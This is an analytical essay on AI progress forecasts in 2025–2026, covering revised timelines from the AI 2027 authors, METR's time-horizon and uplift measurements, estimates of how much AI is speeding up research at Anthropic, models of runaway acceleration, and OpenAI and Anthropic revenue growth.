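Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them in 2026. The table shows their median forecasts, but the milestone they forecast changes over that period. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman coder is slightly more demanding, and a superhuman AI researcher is more demanding still, because the company would rather keep it than all its human researchers.

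| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | later than 2027 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Until November, Lifland's changes had nearly canceled out. His coding median was back at 2030, where it had been sixteen months before.

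AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's new task set and strong results from new models, which together suggested a faster doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change. This part of the revision most resembles the public's reaction to a release, since it rests on how capable a new model seemed. Greenblatt's timelines had shortened too, and in the comments on the update he described views close to Lifland's.

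In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that in August they estimated reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their dates assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't count against these forecasts if companies slow down on purpose.

The largest change came in November, and no release caused it. METR, working inside Anthropic, had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

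A result so unlikely under a model is a good reason to distrust the model, but a weaker reason to trust its replacement. The authors published the replacement within weeks, before they knew why the old model had failed, and warned that it might contain errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He also thinks many people were updating months late, since METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying.

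### Cotra's forecast and its correction

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to revise a forecast within weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR's long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she made her forecast higher because growth might have sped up.

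In February, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median forecast, with ten months of the year left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on 5 March, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November figure was about a working week. If that is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The January forecast was closer, and the result fell at its 80th percentile. METR's tasks had changed by November, so the comparison isn't exact, and the best unreleased models may do better. Still, the result suggests that she overcorrected in March. She had noted that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

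### The sceptics of 2025, a year later

Newport asked whether AI would get much better than GPT-5, and it clearly has. Within sixteen months, the best models' horizon had grown roughly elevenfold, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Other sceptical arguments have proved more accurate.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that he expected progress to take much longer than *AI 2027* suggested. Asked what was holding back coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work", according to Longterm Wiki. A year later, OpenAI's agents could do tasks that take days but still needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. Karpathy's point about reliability therefore still applies, although agents can do far more than they could when he made it.

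In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies struggled to get humanlike work out of AI models because the models don't learn on the job (Patel, 2025). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks this limits them, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He no longer thinks models must learn like employees in ordinary offices before superintelligence arrives, because automated AI research could come first and remove the limitation.

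Marcus has changed his forecast least. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that AI has solved approximately none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024 and has barely affected the world economy. He adds that Musk predicted AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 and now promises superhuman digital work by the end of 2027. The criticism of Musk is fair, but it doesn't show that capabilities have stalled. Marcus graded the challenges himself, six days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, and almost no person could meet some of them, such as writing at the level of a Pulitzer Prize winner.

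In the same article, Marcus quotes Altman as saying in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, but that it may now happen. Altman's expectations just after GPT-5 were apparently more modest than the launch suggested.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from those about how fast and how far it will go. Today's better-informed sceptics mostly dispute the speed. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same explosion above 50%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh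 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

### Models the public couldn't try

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their software. Lifland and colleagues place the model above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch index.

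Anyone could ask GPT-5 for a map and post the result, but to judge Mythos Preview, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic, its chosen partners and a few evaluators. The partners worked mainly on security, so their experience is little evidence of how the model would have done in a payroll office. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also raises expectations that almost nobody can check. Praise for a restricted model is therefore weak evidence, and a lack of complaints is hardly evidence at all. Fixed tests by outsiders with access are stronger evidence.

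Restricted release also makes advances seem to have happened later than they did. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, though its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Someone who waited to try that model would have dated this advance 15 weeks late, almost a full doubling time at the latest rate.

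Public opinion and expert forecasts can then diverge. In November, one of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, told him that this fast progress was "not what I am seeing at all". The reader may be right about his own job, but the evidence that had just led forecasters to revise their estimates came from inside Anthropic, where he couldn't see it.

### How far one release should move a forecast

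Opus 4.6 is a good test of the trend. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster had time horizons for ten models released two and a half months apart. The last is Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes. The other nine are invented and lie exactly on a line that doubles every 131 days. The line predicts about 8 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR measured about 12, or 1.5 times the prediction.

The miss could easily be noise, because 8 hours is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6. If the forecaster refits the line anyway, using ordinary least squares on the logarithm of the horizon, the forecast for a later date moves by:

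shift = miss × [1/n + (x_last − x̄)(x_future − x̄) / S]

Here n is the number of models, x is the release date, x̄ is the average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from that average. Count time in steps of two and a half months, so that the eleven models have dates 0 to 10. Then x̄ is 5, S is 110, and a date ten months after Opus 4.6 is step 14. The bracket comes to 1/11 + (5 × 9)/110, which is exactly one half. The forecast moves by half the miss on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.22. The table compares this with drawing a new line through only the two latest models:

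| Method | Doubling time | Forecast for early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, ignoring Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months | 40 hours |
| Trend refitted with Opus 4.6 | 4.1 months | 49 hours |
| Line through Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 2.1 months | 308 hours |

METR's actual figure was about 40 hours. The old trend matched it exactly by luck, but the two-point line was off by a factor of nearly eight. The refit gives every model equal weight. A forecaster who suspects that the pace has recently changed should give the latest models more weight, though this makes the forecast more sensitive to noise. That problem is growing, since Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

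A release can matter more to a particular hypothesis than to the trend. Greenblatt, for example, cut his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%. That lowered the odds from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, so he treated the evidence of 2025 as roughly 1.9 times as likely if automation would not arrive by then. This is a moderate update for eight months without the jump he had thought plausible. Erdil would need evidence about twice as strong, with a likelihood ratio of 4, to go from 20% to 50%. GPT-5's horizon was six minutes short of the trend, which could not justify a change that large in either direction.

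## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Extending a past trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue at the same rate. That assumption fails if AI does a growing share of AI research, because each improvement then helps speed up the next.

Faster AI research can bring milestones much closer. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace doubles and stays there, the milestone is two years away. If the pace has already doubled and keeps doubling every year, it is only about fifteen months away. But a trend line fitted to 2026 results already includes any speed-up that happened by then, so a forecaster who extends that line and then doubles its slope counts the speed-up twice.

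### Four meanings of "faster"

Claims about this speed-up often mix four quantities. Suppose a researcher at an AI company starts running four agents overnight. She goes from four experiments a week to twelve, but most of the extra ones answer minor questions, so a project that took her six weeks now takes three. Each new model needs six months of research and then six months of training. If all her colleagues gain as much as she does, the research takes three months but the training still takes six, so a new model arrives every nine months instead of every twelve.

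| Quantity | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent activity | How much agents run | From none to four agents a night |
| Research output | How much code and how many experiments people produce | 3 times as much |
| Researcher uplift | How much faster people finish equally valuable work | 2 times as fast |
| Capability progress | How quickly the company's models improve | 1.33 times as fast |

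Companies most often publish measures of activity and output because these are the easiest to count. AGI dates depend on capability progress, which can rise far less than either.

### Activity and output at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. An agent that spends all night repeating a failed approach also adds to these totals, so they measure how much researchers rely on agents but not how much the agents achieve.

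OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Its available computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't account for all of the increase. Falling demand for technical help may be better evidence that agents are helping. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments because attendance fell. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these figures.

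At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's first time-horizon paper, estimated how much of an overstatement it is. He used the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use to combine two inputs that can partly replace each other:

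uplift = M^β

Here M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With an M of 8 and a β of 0.5, uplift is √8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with coding. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. A β of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.9, and 0.7 would give 4.3.

The extra code may also be less valuable than the old code. Kwa points out that AI may use more lines to do the same job and may help most with the code that matters least. Allowing for both lowers his estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

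### Experiments on uplift

Trials that randomly assign access to AI measure uplift more directly. In METR's first such trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result came from tools that are now old. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they might have to do them without AI.

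Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most can hide most of its effect. Suppose a developer has six tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and four that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 35, a saving of 68%. If the developer leaves out the four longer tasks, the experiment finds a saving of only 10%. This example is hypothetical, but one participant described avoiding tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to work without AI.

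Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) published one in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. These figures are weak evidence, since the developers in the 2025 experiment were wrong about even the direction of AI's effect on their speed.

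METR's latest experiment gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.) METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

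Anthropic released the two models four months apart, so this gain came much faster than the one survey respondents reported over a whole year. The choice of task probably explains some of the difference, because a program can check a script's running time within minutes. The pilot compares one AI with another, so it can't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

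The best public evidence on capability progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

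METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. The estimate varies with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
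| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high an estimate of the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

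Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased internal models rule out that explanation, but not a jump combined with a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Since the jump happens only once, the pace to project forward on this reading is about 1.6 times the old one, not 1.9.

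METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. One may be large-scale reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist suspects reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

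Computing power is the most disputed of the other causes. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But companies also need computing power for the experiments that precede training. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%.

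Tadepalli makes a rough calculation using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share. The result depends on whether Anthropic's research compute grew that much faster than before, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives.

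Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning about AI's share. METR's surprise at the result is some reassurance, because people who expect a small effect are less likely to read a large one into ambiguous data. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

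In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two plausible. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

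### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra's calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. If AI has sped up only the search for methods, that search must have more than doubled its pace to double progress overall. She puts the increase at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
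2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labor, so labor must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more labor every month. After several months of this, she guesses that the uplift may be about tenfold.

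A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This differs from having ten times as many staff, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt used the same definition and thought it very unlikely that AI had reached even a fourfold uplift at Anthropic at that point.

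The first step depends on how much of past progress came from better methods. Call that share w. To multiply overall progress by g, the search for methods has to speed up by 1 + (g − 1)/w. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to a w between two thirds and one half. The table applies the same range to other values of g and then squares the result, as in her second step:

| Overall progress due to AI | Pace of finding better methods | Labor uplift needed |
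|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress thus becomes about 2 to 25 for uplift, even before the third step. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. She notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift from internal models that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, but self-reports have been unreliable before.

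Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5 gives overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before. That is at the bottom of METR's range and about equal to its estimate with all developers included. Kwa used spring data and counted only help with code, so actual uplift in October was probably higher. Still, for AI alone to have doubled the pace of progress, uplift would have to be at least two and a half times Kwa's figure. Either uplift rose very quickly over the summer, or AI less than doubled the pace of progress. METR could help settle this by repeating its pilot with a group that has no AI and with tasks that require more judgment.

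### Why the loop may not run away

If today's acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, separates two conclusions in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully. He sees it as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. That depends on three links:

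- **From capability to labor.** Better models do more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labor.
- **From labor to total research effort.** More labor helps only as far as there is computing power to test its ideas. He finds this link somewhat stronger than before.
- **From effort to capability.** More effort produces better models, though good ideas get harder to find. He finds this link slightly stronger.

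The links can be written as three numbers. Let capability mean something that can double, such as how much a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and hold the supply of chips fixed. Each doubling of capability brings a doublings of labor, each doubling of labor brings b doublings of total effort, and each doubling of all the effort spent so far brings c doublings of capability. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of capability comes faster than the one before only if:

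a × b × c > 1

Here are two invented companies that differ only in how much computing power limits their research:

| | Computing matters less | Computing matters more |
|---|---|---|
| a (capability to labor) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b (labor to effort) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| c (effort to capability) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| a × b × c | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| First doubling of capability | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 3.8 months | 7.1 months |
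| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 10.1 months |

Both companies have fully automated research, and an observer would struggle to tell them apart in the first year, but only the first company's progress keeps accelerating. An observed doubling of speed doesn't show which kind of company Anthropic is, because replacing human labor with AI speeds up research in both.

The value of b may also fall over time. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and its researchers have 60 ideas worth testing. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 120, the laboratory can test 100 of them, a gain of two thirds. If AI doubles the number again, the laboratory can still test only 100. It can pick better ideas or design smaller tests, so the second doubling still helps, but less than the first. Davidson thinks the assessment rules out the strongest version of this objection, in which faster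 labor would hardly have helped without faster growth in compute. The assessment leaves open the possibility that compute will become the limit later, which he always considered more plausible. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so a company that couldn't scale up its training would never find them.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Kwa also estimates that compute is growing about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research effort 1.6-fold even if labor stays the same. But progress that depends on new chips can't go much faster than companies can build and power them.

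Human work could limit the loop as well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI made half the work of AI research a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast. AI would have to take over more than 90% of the work to make research ten times faster, no matter how quickly it did its share.

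In real research, extra code seems to be useful even without a proportional increase in other work. If it weren't, Kwa points out, researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double their output of code, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Its researchers must have found ways to use more code, for instance by running a test where they would once have stopped to think. The argument is weaker if much of the new code is barely useful.

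Deciding what to study and judging the results are still the least automated parts of AI research. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on the central questions of unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would for a conference. They rejected both agent-written papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and complained of bizarre experiments and unsupported conclusions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have been hard on rivals to their own work. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) also concludes that AI can't yet do so, based on early results from Epoch AI's new test, InnovationEval.

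Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the debate about runaway progress is less reliable than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. For example, a company could measure b directly by giving similar research teams the same AI help but different amounts of computing power, then comparing how much each team improves a model.

Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never led to runaway acceleration. A developer could build an automated researcher by 2028 without such acceleration, because AI research can't run without people until that system exists.

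## Revenue, spending and computing power

AI developers' revenue matters to AGI dates for two reasons. It is a sign of how much useful work AI does, since customers seldom keep paying for work they can't use. It also pays for researchers and for more computing power, which helps developers build better models that earn more revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop.

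Revenue does not always track a company's computing power or the progress of its models. A company can buy chips with investors' money while earning very little, and it can keep earning from models that have stopped improving.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a past period, such as a year. Epoch AI defines annualized revenue, also called a run rate, as recent revenue (often one month's) extrapolated over a year. The two differ a lot when a company is growing fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $9 billion but booked only about half that for the year, because it had started the year at a run rate of $1 billion.

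The best revenue figures for Anthropic come from its October 2026 IPO filing. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million the next year and $4.6 billion the year after that, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). An amended filing a week later reported $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI has put off a public listing until 2027 at the earliest, so its figures come from company statements and leaks. The table shows both companies' annualized revenue, using data from You and Bye and from Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

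| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | about $20 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI books only the share the cloud provider passes on to it, while Anthropic books the full price (You and Bye). The difference matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue goes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But Anthropic's revenue is larger under either method. It booked $17.0 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI booked $10 billion, so OpenAI would be ahead only if the cloud providers kept more than four fifths of the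 price of Anthropic's marketplace sales.

### Results against projections

Anthropic has repeatedly beaten its own projections. It expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its actual revenue was $11.6 billion, and its operating profit was $974 million. In summer 2025, it had reportedly told investors not to expect a profitable full year before 2028, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

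Outside forecasters also did better on OpenAI than on Anthropic. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. Continuing those trends from the start of 2026 gives annualized revenue of $38 billion for Anthropic and $43 billion for OpenAI by mid-August. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The result for Anthropic was far too low, even though Epoch AI had called such extrapolation aggressive because growth this fast often slows and both companies expected less.

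*AI 2027* projected revenue for 2025 fairly accurately, though slightly too low. The leading company's annualized revenue has since more than tripled, to Anthropic's $68 billion. But events overall were moving more slowly than in the scenario, so anyone judging progress by revenue would have thought AI was on schedule when capabilities were behind.

### Why growth usually slows

Young companies grow fast partly because they start from almost nothing. A new product first reaches the customers who need it most, and later customers are fewer or harder to persuade. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, as Anthropic partly did, but only until the rival has few left. You and Bye describe a typical path on which annual growth slows from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% or 30% of a mature technology company.

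The quarterly figures for 2026 show some slowing. OpenAI's first-quarter figure comes from a press report relayed by Augment, and its second-quarter figure is inferred from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | |
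| Second | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | about 75% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | about 48% |

Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% while OpenAI's sped up, so looking at either company alone would be misleading. Growth of 48% a quarter is about 4.7-fold a year, the same rate as the two companies' combined growth in 2025. The unusually fast growth in spring looks like a temporary burst on top of a steady and still very fast trend.

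You and Bye suggest that such a burst might happen when AI becomes good enough for many new uses. They think coding agents reached that threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT once turned a niche technology into a mass product. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, passed an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and then grew more slowly in 2024, when it tripled. More such thresholds, for example in office work outside coding, could each bring another burst, but growth should keep slowing if coding was the last big one for a while.

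### How long growth would have to last

If revenue grows by a constant factor g each year, the time to reach a target is:

years = ln(target / current) / ln(g)

If the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, half of that goes to pay, and half of the pay is for cognitive work, then world pay for cognitive work is $30 trillion a year. These assumptions are rough. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at an annual rate of $108 billion, or about 0.4% of that $30 trillion. The table shows how many years they would need to reach larger shares.

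| Yearly growth | 1% ($300 billion) | 10% ($3 trillion) | 50% ($15 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 | 8.2 | 12.2 |

At threefold growth a year, the companies would reach 10% in August 2029. If growth instead followed the typical path (tripling in the first year, doubling in the second, rising 50% in the third and 25% a year after that), they would reach it in about 2034. The growth rate matters much more than the assumptions about pay. Doubling the $30 trillion would delay the August 2029 date by less than eight months.

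AI's revenue as a share of the world's cognitive pay can understate its share of cognitive work, because AI usually costs much less than the person who would otherwise do the job. If AI did work at a tenth of the human wage, revenue equal to 1% of the world's cognitive pay would correspond to 10% of the world's cognitive work. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so revenue could stay small even as AI came close to meeting that definition. Revenue can also overstate AI's share, because some of it comes from work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

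### When revenue misleads about capability

Revenue can lag well behind AI capabilities. Companies need time to change how they work and to give a better agent access to records such as payroll. Competition also lowers prices. If customers use four times as much AI at half the price, revenue only doubles. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only about 4% of its third-quarter revenue, so falling prices explain little of its slowdown.

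Models that a company holds back bring in little or no revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, for example, barely reflects Mythos-class models, which general customers could not buy until June. If developers keep more of their best systems for internal research, revenue will become a worse measure of the most advanced AI capabilities.

Revenue can also rise without better models, as more people adopt existing ones. You and Bye expect that sales would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow. Anthropic's filing includes a figure that seems relevant. Its net revenue retention, which compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, was about 900%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Existing customers were therefore spending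 about nine times as much, so new customers can't account for most of the growth. But a bank could produce this figure either by giving Claude to nine times as many employees or by having its employees give Claude much bigger jobs.

Some of the revenue is weak evidence of useful work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, according to Nolan. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, so a few companies' decisions can noticeably change the total.

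### The effect on the wider economy

If AI already did a large share of the economy's work, productivity (output per hour worked) should be rising quickly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains from AI so far "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it.

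The figure is only 0.3%, despite one of the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, because most of the money goes to imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and $7 billion of that buys foreign chips, the project directly adds only $3 billion to US GDP. Furman's estimate therefore largely reflects where the chips come from and is weak evidence of how capable the models are.

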